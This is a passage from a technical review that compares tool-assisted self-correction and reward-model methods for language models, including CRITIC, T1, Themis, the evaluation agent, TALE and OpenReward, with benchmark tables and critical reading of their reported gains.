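Another method, which uses no search, samples 20 answers to the same question and takes the share that agree with the original answer as the confidence score. On HotpotQA, it gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one 83% of the time, the same as CRITIC. CRITIC did better by five points on AmbigNQ and seven on TriviaQA.

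### Wrong verdicts and failed repairs

The last column of the table shows what Gou and colleagues call the oracle condition. An answer key picks out the wrong answers and only those enter the loop, so the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. No such key is available when the model is in use, but the gap between the last two columns shows how much worse the results are when the model judges its own answers.

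On GSM8K, ChatGPT's first programs solved 956 of the 1,319 problems. The ordinary loop repaired 117 of the 363 wrong programs but broke 41 right ones, a net gain of 76. With the answer key, the loop repaired about 151 and broke none. The model's faulty verdicts therefore lowered the number solved by about 75, or 5.7 percentage points. The model broke 41 right programs and left unrepaired about 34 wrong ones that it could have fixed.

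Even with the answer key, about 212 programs stayed wrong. ChatGPT therefore could not fix most of the remaining errors within four rounds, even when it was told which programs were wrong. A better judge would not have helped with those errors unless it also explained them better.

Gou and colleagues quote a more extreme case from earlier work on Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers without tools. Self-Refine lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model on GSM8K from 71.3% to 26.7%. When an answer key was used to choose which programs to revise, the same method raised accuracy to 76.2%. Papers on self-correction that report only results obtained with an answer key can make a method look helpful even if it lowers accuracy without one.

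Gou and colleagues examined a sample of 100 factual questions from HotpotQA by hand. Invented or misread facts made up 36% of the errors in the first answers and 7% of the errors after the loop. Of the errors after the loop, a tenth were right answers that the loop had changed to wrong ones, and almost half were acceptable answers marked wrong because the dataset's label was ambiguous, wrong or out of date. The scores in the table therefore understate how often the final answers were right.

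The loop also gives the model several attempts, which could help even without a critique. To test this, Gou and colleagues sampled fresh answers and used the answer key to pick the best one. For ChatGPT, rewriting with a critique scored 3.3 points higher on average, by exact match. The smaller Llama 2 models often did better with fresh attempts, so a critique is useful only if the model can act on it. On TriviaQA, the 13B model reached 75.0% with fresh attempts and 59.5% by rewriting.

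### The toxicity test used a learned scorer

CRITIC's third task was to continue a text without writing anything offensive. The tool was Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity overall and on six attributes, such as insult and profanity. The critique was one sentence giving the highest attribute score, for example that the text has 39% toxicity of insult. The model rewrote its text until the overall score fell below 10%, up to a limit of four rounds.

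Perspective API is a classifier trained on human ratings. Unlike a search engine or an interpreter, it returns a judgement rather than evidence for the model to weigh. It does the job of a separate reward model, and the policy only rewrites its answers.

Gou and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 50% for toxicity. When the API scored the text, the share fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When ChatGPT scored its own text instead, the share rose slightly to 22.3%, so the whole improvement on this task came from the separate scorer.

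However, the same API also produced the test scores, so the loop was lowering the number used to measure its success. The evaluation had no human ratings to show whether people would find the texts less offensive. Earlier work had used the API as a training reward, and reinforcement learning reduced GPT-2's share from 52.0% to 4.4% with one method and 3.5% with another. A learned score can evidently guide rewriting as well as training, but in both cases the score may improve more than the text does.

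### CRITIC on later models

Tie and colleagues reran CRITIC on nine models, most of them newer than those in the original study. They used about 100 questions per dataset, so a difference of five points amounts to about five questions. The table compares CRITIC with a direct answer and with a prompt to reason step by step, neither of which used a tool.

| Model | HotpotQA: direct | Step by step | CRITIC | GSM8K: direct | Step by step | CRITIC |
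|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 90.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.6 | 89.9 | 84.8 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 97.4 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 94.9 |
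| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 94.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 62.4 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 63.4 | 81.4 | 90.8 |

CRITIC gained an average of 2.5 points over direct answers on HotpotQA and nothing on GSM8K. The paper's summary table lists a loss of 9 points on GSM8K, which does not match these per-model results. CRITIC did worse than step-by-step answers, a harder baseline, for six of the nine models on HotpotQA and eight of the nine on GSM8K. Problems with the format of QwQ-32B's answers may explain part of its large gains, since it is a reasoning model but its direct answers on GSM8K were worse than those of a 7B model.

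Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did gain from CRITIC on HotpotQA, while the two smallest models did worse with it on both datasets. This fits the original finding that stronger models make better use of the loop. But Tie and colleagues did not run CRITIC without its tools, so their results cannot show how much search contributed.

They did make that comparison for Reflexion, a method in which a model writes a reflection on a failed attempt and then tries again. On HotpotQA, Reflexion lowered average accuracy by 11.2 points without tools and raised it by 7.2 with them. Search may not account for the whole gain, because a sample run with tools ends with a message that the answer is correct. If the other runs worked the same way, the method also received feedback based on the answer key.

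None of the nine models is current, and several already solved more than 95% of the GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning alone. Testing CRITIC on models from late 2026 would require much harder questions.

### T1: filter with a tool, then score

CRITIC can damage a right answer by rewriting it. T1 avoids this by having a small model write up to 64 solutions and then choosing among them without rewriting any. Kang and colleagues tested three models from late 2024 that are tiny by current standards: SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion.

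An experiment by Kang and colleagues motivated the design. They gave Llama models calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers and asked whether the stated result was right. Half of the results were wrong by at most 5%. The 1B model became much less accurate as the calculations got longer, while a 3B model's accuracy stayed steady. Most of the 1B model's decline disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the check.

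T1 applies this idea in two stages. Its choice among $N$ solutions is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} f(x, y) \times r(x, y)$$

where $f$ is the tool's verdict, either 0 or 1, and $r$ is a score from a reward model. A solution that fails the tool check gets a total of zero, however high its reward.

For maths, the small model reads the problem and a solution, then writes a Python program that prints "True" or "False" as the verdict. For knowledge questions, a retriever finds three Wikipedia abstracts and the model compares the solution's factual statements with them. A statement that the abstracts neither confirm nor contradict counts as correct, so a failed search can let a wrong solution through but doesn't cause a right one to be rejected.

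A reward model therefore still does half of the judging. Kang and colleagues tried two kinds, both built from the same small model as the policy. One is a generative verifier, which adds only a small set of trained weights to the frozen policy, so using it still counts as self-evaluation. The other is a process reward model, whose training changes all the weights, so it is closer to a separate reward model.

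Both reward models learned to judge from other models. GPT-4o mini read the small model's solutions to about 7,500 training problems from each maths dataset and wrote eight verifications and four checking programs per problem. The small model then learned to reproduce them, a process called distillation. The process reward model learned from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Without distillation, the small models struggled to verify solutions. To measure the tool's effect, Kang and colleagues compared the distilled reward models with and without the code filter.

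### The argument about memorisation

Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why small models need tools. Suppose a verifier must decide whether $a + b = c$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $M - 1$. There are roughly $2M^3$ possible combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Using an earlier theorem from learning theory, they argue that any learner with close to the lowest possible error must store an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as $M^3$:

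$$I(X; \theta \mid P) = \Omega(M^3)$$

Here $X$ is the training data, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $P$ is the distribution of the examples, and $I$ measures how much information about the data the weights contain. If $a$ and $b$ are below 1,000, there are about two billion combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. If a tool can decide whether $a + b = c$, the weights don't have to store any information about these combinations, and $I$ falls to zero.

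The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that the tool always returns the right verdict. The first result treats addition as a table to memorise, but a model can also learn to add digit by digit and carry, which takes little memory and works on numbers it has never seen. That would more easily explain the 3B model's steady accuracy on long calculations. Kang and colleagues call the theorems conceptual illustrations in idealised settings. The memorisation argument is more convincing for facts such as a person's birthday, which a model has to store or look up because no procedure can derive it from their name.

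A further theorem concerns selection. If half of the policy's solutions are right, and a verifier accepts a share $q$ of the right ones and a share $1 - p$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

$$\frac{q}{q + (1 - p)}$$

as $N$ grows. This is the same odds calculation as for the generation-verification gap, so a filter that removes more of the wrong solutions raises the limit.

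The theorem holds $q$ fixed, but a real filter also rejects correct solutions, for example when the checking program has a bug. If the filter halved both shares, the limit would not change. Kang and colleagues list the rejection of correct solutions as a limitation, because the reward model cannot recover a solution that the filter has rejected.

### T1's best-of-N results

The experiments used a weighted form of best-of-N, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. T1 therefore also benefits from agreement among the samples.

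On MATH500, the code filter improved all three small models with either kind of reward model. With the process reward model and the filter, Llama 3.2 1B beat a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B. With the same setup, Qwen2.5 0.5B needed 16 solutions to match a single answer from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Gains were smaller on the easier GSM8K, where the reward models already worked fairly well.

The 1B model beat the 8B model by sampling much more. On average, it wrote 574 tokens for a solution and 611 for the checking program, or about 76,000 tokens for 64 solutions and their checks. If compute per token is proportional to model size, the 8B model could use the same compute to write about 16 solutions of the same length and take a majority vote. The result is still useful for someone whose device cannot hold the larger model, which is the use Kang and colleagues have in mind.

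Kang and colleagues also kept the 1B model writing the solutions but replaced its generative verifier with larger distilled ones, up to 8B. The 1B verifier with the code filter beat the 8B verifier without it, so running code helped more than using a separate judge with eight times as many parameters. The filter added only about 14% to the computation for verification, because the 1B verifier already wrote 4,431 tokens per solution. The filter also improved the larger verifiers, though by less.

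The filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, and on medium-difficulty problems. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest problems. A likely reason, which also limited CRITIC in maths, is that a checking program can repeat a calculation exactly but still be based on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

Kang and colleagues also compared T1 with the approach behind Themis, the reward model that calls tools. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, rather than using the original 7B model, on verifications from GPT-4o that included Python code in the reasoning. On MATH, this version beat both distilled reward models without tools, but T1 beat it when using either of those reward models. All of these judges came from the same 1B model, so the result suggests that, at this size, a separate tool-based filter works better than a tool call inside the judge's reasoning.

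## A reward model that calls tools: Themis

Li and colleagues published the original Themis in 2023. It is a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to call tools before it scores an answer. The version that T1 beat is much smaller.

Li and colleagues built Themis from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained a plain scalar reward model from the same base for comparison. The two differ in that Themis can call tools, writes out its reasoning before it scores, and is trained on examples of tool calls and reasoning.

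### From answer to score in five stages

Themis reads a question and one answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the answer says that someone who has 60 strawberries and gives 12 to each of two friends has 34 left. Themis handles it as follows:

1. Thought: the model writes whether it needs a tool. Here it decides to check the arithmetic.
2. Action: it names a tool and writes the input, in this case the calculator and the six calculations in the answer.
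3. Observation: a program runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The calculator reports that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34.
4. Rationale: the model writes what the result means for the answer, which is that the wrong remainder makes the final total wrong too.
5. Reward: the model outputs one number, as a plain reward model does.

The model can repeat the first three stages, for example to look up a date and then the weather on that date. Themis is a cross between a reasoning judge and a scalar reward model because it writes out its reasoning but gives its verdict as a number.

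### The training objective

Themis keeps the pairwise loss of a plain reward model and adds language-modelling losses, which train it to reproduce example traces of tool use:

$$L = L_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L_{\text{tool}}(t) + \beta\, L_{\text{observation}}(t)\big) + \omega\, L_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tool calls in the example. Each term in the brackets is the negative log probability the model assigns to one part of the trace. $L_{\text{tool}}$ covers the thought and the action, $L_{\text{observation}}$ covers the tool's result, and $L_{\text{rationale}}$ covers the closing reasoning. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ are all 1 in the standard version. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves only the pairwise loss, which gives the plain reward model.

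The observation term is odd because, when Themis is in use, a program supplies the tool's result, so the model never has to write it. Training on this term teaches the model to predict what a search engine or weather service would return. That may help the model read such results, but could also encourage it to memorise them.

Tools sometimes fail, so Li and colleagues blanked out 1% of the observations at random during training.

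### A dataset built around the tools

No existing preference dataset included traces of tool use, so Li and colleagues made one, called TARA. They report 13,604 training items and 1,469 test items, although the test counts for the separate categories add up to 1,529. Each item has a question, a right answer and a wrong one. Seven tools cover seven of the eight categories, and the remaining category needs two of those tools in sequence.

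| Category | Questions and right answers | Wrong answers | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | GSM8K | GPT-4 | 877 | 154 |
| Code | HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks) | A code model's failed programs | 486 | 189 |
| Translator | MLQA (questions in seven languages) | GPT-4 | 1,682 | 300 |
| Google search | WebGPT Comparisons | The same dataset | 3,932 | 134 |
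| Wikipedia search | Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 5,399 | 284 |
| Calendar | Templates | Altered right answers | 320 | 166 |
| Weather | Templates and a weather service | Altered right answers | 476 | 158 |
| Calendar, then weather | Templates | Altered right answers | 432 | 144 |

GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for 58% of the training items, with instructions to make them hard to distinguish from the right ones. In separate roles, it also wrote the tool calls and the rationales. Li and colleagues then made GPT-4's wrong answers match the right ones in punctuation and sentence structure, so that a model could not identify the right answer by its format. They threw out traces with invalid calls, errors in the tool's output or more than three rounds of tool use.

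The way some categories were built favours a judge with tools. The right answers to the weather questions came from the same weather service that Themis can call when it judges them. Without that service, a model can't check the humidity in Aleppo on a particular day in June 2023. GSM8K's solutions put markup around every calculation, so the calculator can check each one without having to find it in the text, as it would have to with ordinary answers.

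Google search is the exception because its data come from WebGPT Comparisons, which contains pairs of long answers that people compared. This category is therefore the closest to the preference data that developers normally train on.

### Results on TARA

In the main experiment, a single Themis model learned to use all the tools. It picked the right answer 93.3% of the time on average, compared with 75.6% for the plain reward model. The gap was largest on translation, where Themis scored 90.9% and the plain model scored 33.7%. The plain model did better on Google search, with 72.4% to Themis's 64.9%.

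If the average gives the eight categories equal weight, translation alone supplies about 7 of the 17.7 points. Li and colleagues name poor understanding of low-resource languages as a weakness of plain reward models, but a model that understood nothing would guess and score about 50%. To score only 33.7%, the plain model must have learned some cue that pointed to the wrong answer in two thirds of the pairs. The cue might be a surface feature that marks right answers in other categories and wrong ones in translation. Whatever the cue is, part of the gap comes from the plain model's reliance on it rather than from the translations Themis received.

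The loss on Google search is about 10 of 134 items, which could easily be chance. Search may also help little here because people who compare two long answers weigh clarity and completeness as well as truth, and a search result rarely shows which of two mostly accurate answers explains its subject better. Themis led 69.5% to 66.7% in a larger test by Li and colleagues, which used about 2,400 pairs from the same source and much more human preference data in training. So tools probably do not hurt on this kind of data, but the benefit is far smaller than the headline average.

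Themis also needed more training than the plain model, which reached its best accuracy after one pass through the data. During training, the number of tool calls rose and then fell, while the number of incorrect calls decreased. Larger versions, up to 33 billion parameters, did better.

### How much of the gain comes from the tools

The plain model writes nothing before it scores, so Themis might be more accurate because it writes out its reasoning, whether or not it calls a tool. Themis is also trained on GPT-4's traces, whereas the plain model is trained only on which answer is better. Li and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one, they set $\omega$ to 0, so that the model got no training in writing the rationale, and accuracy on TARA clearly fell. Written reasoning therefore accounts for some of the advantage.

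In the other ablation they set $\beta$ to 0, and report that the observation also contributes, mostly on questions that need two tools. This doesn't test Themis without tools, because $\beta$ only controls whether the model trains to predict the tool's result. The model still learns to call tools, and presumably still reads what they return. Neither ablation includes a model that writes the same kind of rationales without outside evidence, so they can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of writing rationales.

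Written critiques can improve a reward model without any tools. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models on preference data to which a language model had added written critiques of the answers. For a reward model built from LLaMA-7B, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 54.5% to 75.0%, a larger gain than Themis's average of 17.7 points on TARA. Critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered accuracy to 43.1%, so the benefit depends heavily on the critic's ability. The gain from GPT-4 Turbo's critiques is not directly comparable to Themis's, because Themis writes its own rationales when it judges and, at 7 billion parameters, is much less capable than GPT-4. Still, some of Themis's gain may come from its written rationales rather than its tools.

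The better evidence that tool results affect the score comes from a test in which Li and colleagues altered those results for items that Themis had judged correctly. One question asked about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023. The right answer and the weather service's result were both "Sunny". They changed the result to "Raining", which made that answer wrong. Accuracy measured against the altered results was only slightly lower, so Themis's judgments mostly matched the evidence it was given. Li and colleagues conclude that the model bases its decisions on observations from the tools.

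That conclusion seems right for the items tested, but the same behaviour is a weakness when the tool is wrong. A judge that accepts "Raining" because an experimenter typed it will also accept a false statement from a web page. Li and colleagues argue that the rationale stage protects Themis from bad results. In one of their two examples, a Wikipedia search fails, and the model still rejects "Standard Mandarin" as the name of the Chinese writing system because Mandarin is a spoken language. In the other, an empty query returns a dictionary entry for "none", and the model ignores it. Both results were plainly useless, though. A plausible but false result is harder to spot, and the altered weather reports suggest that Themis would usually accept it.

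The tools' share of the gain must also vary by category. A model cannot work out yesterday's weather by reasoning, so it needs a tool for that, but with careful reasoning it could calculate that 60 − 24 is 36 without a calculator.

### Results outside the dataset

TARA's test items come from the same sources, templates and GPT-4 prompts as its training items. A judge could do well on them by learning how this dataset makes its wrong answers and which tool exposes each type. The ablations cannot rule this out, because they use the same test items. Tests on other data are more informative:

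| Test | Training data | Plain reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 150 pairs | TARA only | 35.8% | 55.0% |
| HH-RLHF, the same pairs | TARA and 500 HH-RLHF pairs | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TARA only | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Trick questions translated from Chinese | TARA only | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| HH-RLHF, larger experiment | TARA, WebGPT Comparisons and 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs | 72.3% | 77.6% |

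HH-RLHF is a set of human preferences about how helpful and harmless a chat assistant's answers are. In the first row, Themis leads the plain model by 19 points, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that it generalises. But with only 150 pairs, Themis's score of 55.0% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Most of its lead comes from the plain model again scoring well below 50%. A much smaller plain reward model, built from BERT-Large with 340 million parameters, scored 51.7%.

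After training on 500 pairs of the new kind, both 7B models improved a lot and the lead shrank to five or six pairs. The version of Themis trained without the observation loss scored 71.7%, slightly better than the standard version, so learning to predict tool results had no visible benefit here.

TruthfulQA gives stronger support. It has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and Li and colleagues counted the option each reward model scored highest as its answer. For "What did CERN do in 2012?", a Google search confirmed that CERN discovered the Higgs boson. Themis scored that option 6.96 and the other three, including that CERN ended the world, below −21. Themis's overall lead of 6.1 percentage points corresponds to about 50 questions, too many to attribute to chance.

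Both scores are low in absolute terms. Random choice would get 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model. Li and colleagues note that Themis beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by 7.3 points. This is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because the plain 7B reward model also beat Gopher. In addition, TruthfulQA's designers chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and *Scaling Language Models* reports that larger models of several families tended to do worse on them.

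In the larger experiment, both judges trained on plenty of ordinary preference data, and Themis still led by about 5 points on HH-RLHF. This is useful evidence that the method can work beyond TARA, but the test pairs resemble part of the training data, so the result doesn't show much about transfer to new kinds of question. Existing transfer results are modest. When You and colleagues ran Themis on three later benchmarks in 2026, it scored between 50% and 52%, close to guessing.

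### Training a policy on Themis's scores

Li and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that judges fixed pairs better also gives a better training signal. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on correct answers from TARA. Then they trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, once with scores from the plain reward model and once with scores from Themis. Vicuna received only the scores, not the tool results or the rationales.

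People compared the two policies' answers to 200 prompts from four domains, and the policy trained with Themis had an average advantage of 32%. The paper's abstract calls this a win rate, but a 32% win rate would normally mean losing or tying most comparisons, so the figure makes more sense as wins minus losses. If so, the lead is too large to be due to chance, even with 200 prompts. The policy trained with Themis led in all four domains, with particularly large improvements on factual questions and arithmetic, where the tools should help most.

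The two policies differed, for example, on a problem about the total mileage of a car that has 1,728 miles on it and then uses up two 20-gallon tanks at 30 miles per gallon. The policy trained with the plain reward model calculated the trip as 1,200 miles, then needlessly divided by 30, got 400, and gave a total of 2,128. The policy trained with Themis added the 1,200 miles and got the correct total, 2,928.

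Li and colleagues also report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a reference text (lower is better). It was 8.14 after fine-tuning, 8.10 after training with the plain reward model and 7.88 after training with Themis. The human comparison deserves more weight, because a model can predict text well and still get a sum wrong.

The training prompts came from TARA, so the experiment shows that Themis works as a reward on the kind of question it was trained to judge. Li and colleagues call this part of the work preliminary. A policy trained on open-ended requests would produce many answers that none of the seven tools can check, and to score those, Themis would have to rely on what Vicuna-7B had already learned.

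The experiment also cannot show that a separate reward model is better than self-evaluation. The policy, the plain reward model and Themis all started as Vicuna-7B, so Themis did not start with knowledge the policy lacked. Its advantage must come from the tools, the written reasoning and the training on GPT-4's traces, and a policy could in principle have all three. To test whether separation matters, researchers would have to train the policy on the same traces, let it score its own answers with the same tools, and compare its scores with those from Themis. None of the ablations includes such a policy. In CRITIC, the smaller Llama 2 models often gained more from a fresh attempt than from a critique, which suggests that prompting alone would not be enough for a 7B policy, though training might be.

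A reward model that waits for outside services is also slower than one that reads the text once, and Li and colleagues list this delay among their method's limitations. Each new tool took more work to add, since the calendar and weather categories needed their own templates and GPT-4 had to write traces for the rest. Later designs mostly use fewer, more general tools. You and colleagues describe a shift from calculators and various online services to code execution and search, which together can do most of what Themis's seven tools did.

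## Adding web search and code execution to a judge: the evaluation agent and OpenReward

Themis has a custom architecture and was trained on thousands of example traces, so developers cannot simply attach it to the strongest closed model available. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Cambridge and Apple (2025) added tools without further training the language model. Their system, the evaluation agent, wraps the model in a program that runs tools on the two answers and puts the results into the judge's prompt.

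### How the agent chooses a tool

The agent compares two answers to the same prompt in three steps:

1. **Assessment.** The model reads each answer and fills in a short form. For web search, the form asks whether the answer contains checkable facts, whether it could come from a wiki page, whether it is a maths solution or a word count, and how likely a search is to help, from 0 to 5. For the other tools, it asks whether running code might help and whether there is any arithmetic worth checking.
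2. **Tools.** The program runs each selected tool on each answer. One tool checks facts on the web. Another uses OpenAI's code interpreter to write and run unit tests. The third uses the same interpreter with instructions for checking maths.
3. **Verdict.** The model reads the prompt, both answers and the tools' results, then picks an answer and gives a short reason.

If no tool looks useful for either answer, the agent returns the verdict of an ordinary judge that reads only the text. If the tools look useful for only one answer, the program chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the agent.

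These fixed steps deliberately leave the model little freedom, because earlier prototypes with fewer steps were unreliable. Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a search tool and a code interpreter with only an ordinary judging prompt. Its accuracy did not improve notably on any of four datasets, and with the longer of two prompts it often failed to return a readable verdict. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models with more training in tool use may need less guidance.

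### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain twenty correct facts and one wrong date, and a judge that reads it as a whole may miss the error. The agent's fact-checker adapts SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. The model breaks the answer into separate claims, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it has eight storeys" with "the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys". For each claim it runs up to three web searches, reads the results and marks the claim true or false. The judge in the final step receives the list of claims, each with a tick or a cross.

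The fact-checker has no mark for claims it cannot verify, so it may give a true but obscure claim the same cross as a false one. T1, by contrast, counts a claim as correct if its search neither confirms nor contradicts it. The final step receives only the ticks and crosses, not the search results, so it cannot detect when the model has misread a page.

The choice of search engine seems to matter less. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more factual long answers, replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE. The two versions' counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which a fact-checker is meant to catch.

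### Search compared with a better prompt

To test the fact-checker, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions. They changed one to three facts in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. The judges had to pick the answer without the planted errors. The table shows the judges' accuracy on this test and on some maths and coding tasks, before and after adding the agent.

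| Answer pairs | Judge | Ordinary judge | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (100) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers (100) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| RewardMATH (483) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH (483) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| APPS competition code (310) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
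| APPS competition code (310) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

The simple prompt asks only for the better text. The ArenaHard prompt, which comes from a benchmark for chat models, gives detailed instructions and has the judge write its own answer first. On long factual answers, changing the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78% without any search. The first row shows an 18-point gain with tools, but the better prompt alone accounts for 15 of those points, leaving a difference of two or three pairs out of 100.

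The 81% and the 80% are also nearly the same measurement, because Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs and final verdicts for both rows, and the agent fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of these pairs. The ArenaHard prompt was therefore almost never used with the agent. A judge that wrote its own answer and also read the fact-checker's list might do better than either, but none of the experiments combined the two.

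Three non-expert human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time when they picked a winner, slightly below GPT-4o with the better prompt. They called 18% of the pairs ties, and counting each tie as half right would lower their score to about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue reduced the annotators' accuracy. Some labels may also be wrong, because GPT-4o mini could have made mistakes in the "better" answer that the team did not notice.

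### Mathematics and code

For a hard maths test, Findeis and colleagues took the 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o got wrong and paired each wrong solution with the dataset's own. The agent scored around 56%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few pairs. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat every version of the agent.

One problem helps explain this. A lemon tree costs \$90 to plant and brings in \$7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. GPT-4o divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12. The dataset's answer is 13, because the owner only breaks even in year 12. Running the calculation in an interpreter also gives 12, so it doesn't expose the mistake. CRITIC and T1 also had trouble catching errors of interpretation.

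The test was also unusually hard for GPT-4o, which had to recognise its own mistakes on problems it could not solve. RewardMATH was not filtered for such problems, and there the agent beat the ArenaHard prompt by almost five points. Code execution can evidently help a judge of maths, but it helps least on problems the judge itself misunderstands.

The coding test used 310 competition problems from the APPS dataset, each with a correct solution from the dataset and a failing one by GPT-4. Ordinary judges picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, compared with about 72% for the agent. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models as judges of software, describes the same result as a rise from below 42% to about 72%.

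That rise is large partly because the ordinary judges did so badly. Guessing would have scored 50%, and always choosing the opposite of the worst ordinary judge would have scored 74%. The ordinary judges favored GPT-4's code, and Findeis and colleagues suggest they may prefer the style of similar models. The judge that ran the code scored about 22 points above guessing. This is still the clearest success for a tool in this study, and it came from tests that a model with no special training wrote for itself.

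### Where the tools made judging worse

Adding tools can also make an accurate judge worse. On RewardBench's easier coding pairs, GPT-4-class judges scored above 97% without tools, and adding the agent lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code interpreter introduced new errors. If a model writes a faulty unit test 10% of the time, a judge that errs only 3% of the time will become less accurate by following the tests.

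On 1,554 RewardBench pairs about chat and safety, where these tools are of little use, the agent fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time and lost less than two points. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the cases in which the agent used a tool and chose wrongly. In nine, the tool did not suit the task. For example, the agent fact-checked both answers to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the ordinary judge was also wrong, so the tools had merely failed to help.

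They recommend using a tool only on the kinds of answer where it is known to work. This is sensible, but someone must first compare each tool with a well-prompted judge.

### Search when a model judges its own answers

The evaluation agent results leave open whether using a second model would have mattered more than adding evidence. *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) varied both. Its prompted judge marks a single short answer true or false. The judge writes its first search query from the question alone, so that a wrong answer does not steer the search. It summarises the top three results, notes what they support or leave open, and writes a better query. After three rounds it gives a verdict. When a model answered that Félix Hernández threw baseball's last perfect game in 2012, TALE found reports of one in June 2023 and rejected the answer.

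Three people who had the reference answers judged the same responses, 300 for each dataset. Badshah and colleagues measured how well each judge matched their majority verdict with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the majority gave the same verdict, and $c$ is the share on which they would match by luck alone. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. All the answers in this table came from GPT-4o mini:

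| Judge | AmbigQA, no search | AmbigQA, TALE | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, TALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (self-evaluation) | 0.381 | 0.914 | 0.375 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.566 | 0.914 | 0.363 | 0.679 |

Switching the judge to another company's model helped on AmbigQA and made no real difference on HotpotQA. Giving the judges search helped much more on both, and self-evaluation then worked as well as using a separate judge. GPT-4o mini accepted 79% of its own AmbigQA answers without search and 59% with TALE, so the search results mostly corrected its leniency.

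TALE also gives the judge more reasoning steps. To test how much the extra steps mattered, Badshah and colleagues limited GPT-4o mini to a single search. Its kappa was 0.658 on AmbigQA and 0.583 on HotpotQA, so one search produced about half of the gain on the first dataset and nearly two thirds on the second. A vote among three models without search reached only 0.609 and 0.527. A fourth round of searching made the verdicts worse, perhaps because the extra material was redundant or confusing. Both datasets use short factual answers, which a search engine can often check directly, so the results may not carry over to essays.

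### OpenReward: training a judge to search

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train *OpenReward*, a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide when and what to search. OpenReward reads a question and two long answers and writes brief reasoning. It can then search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of arXiv papers or PubMed, a medical database. The results go into its context, and it either searches again or ends with its choice, "A" or "B". The prompt tells it to stop searching after two failed attempts.

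Its training reward combines the verdict with the choice of tool:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{verdict}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

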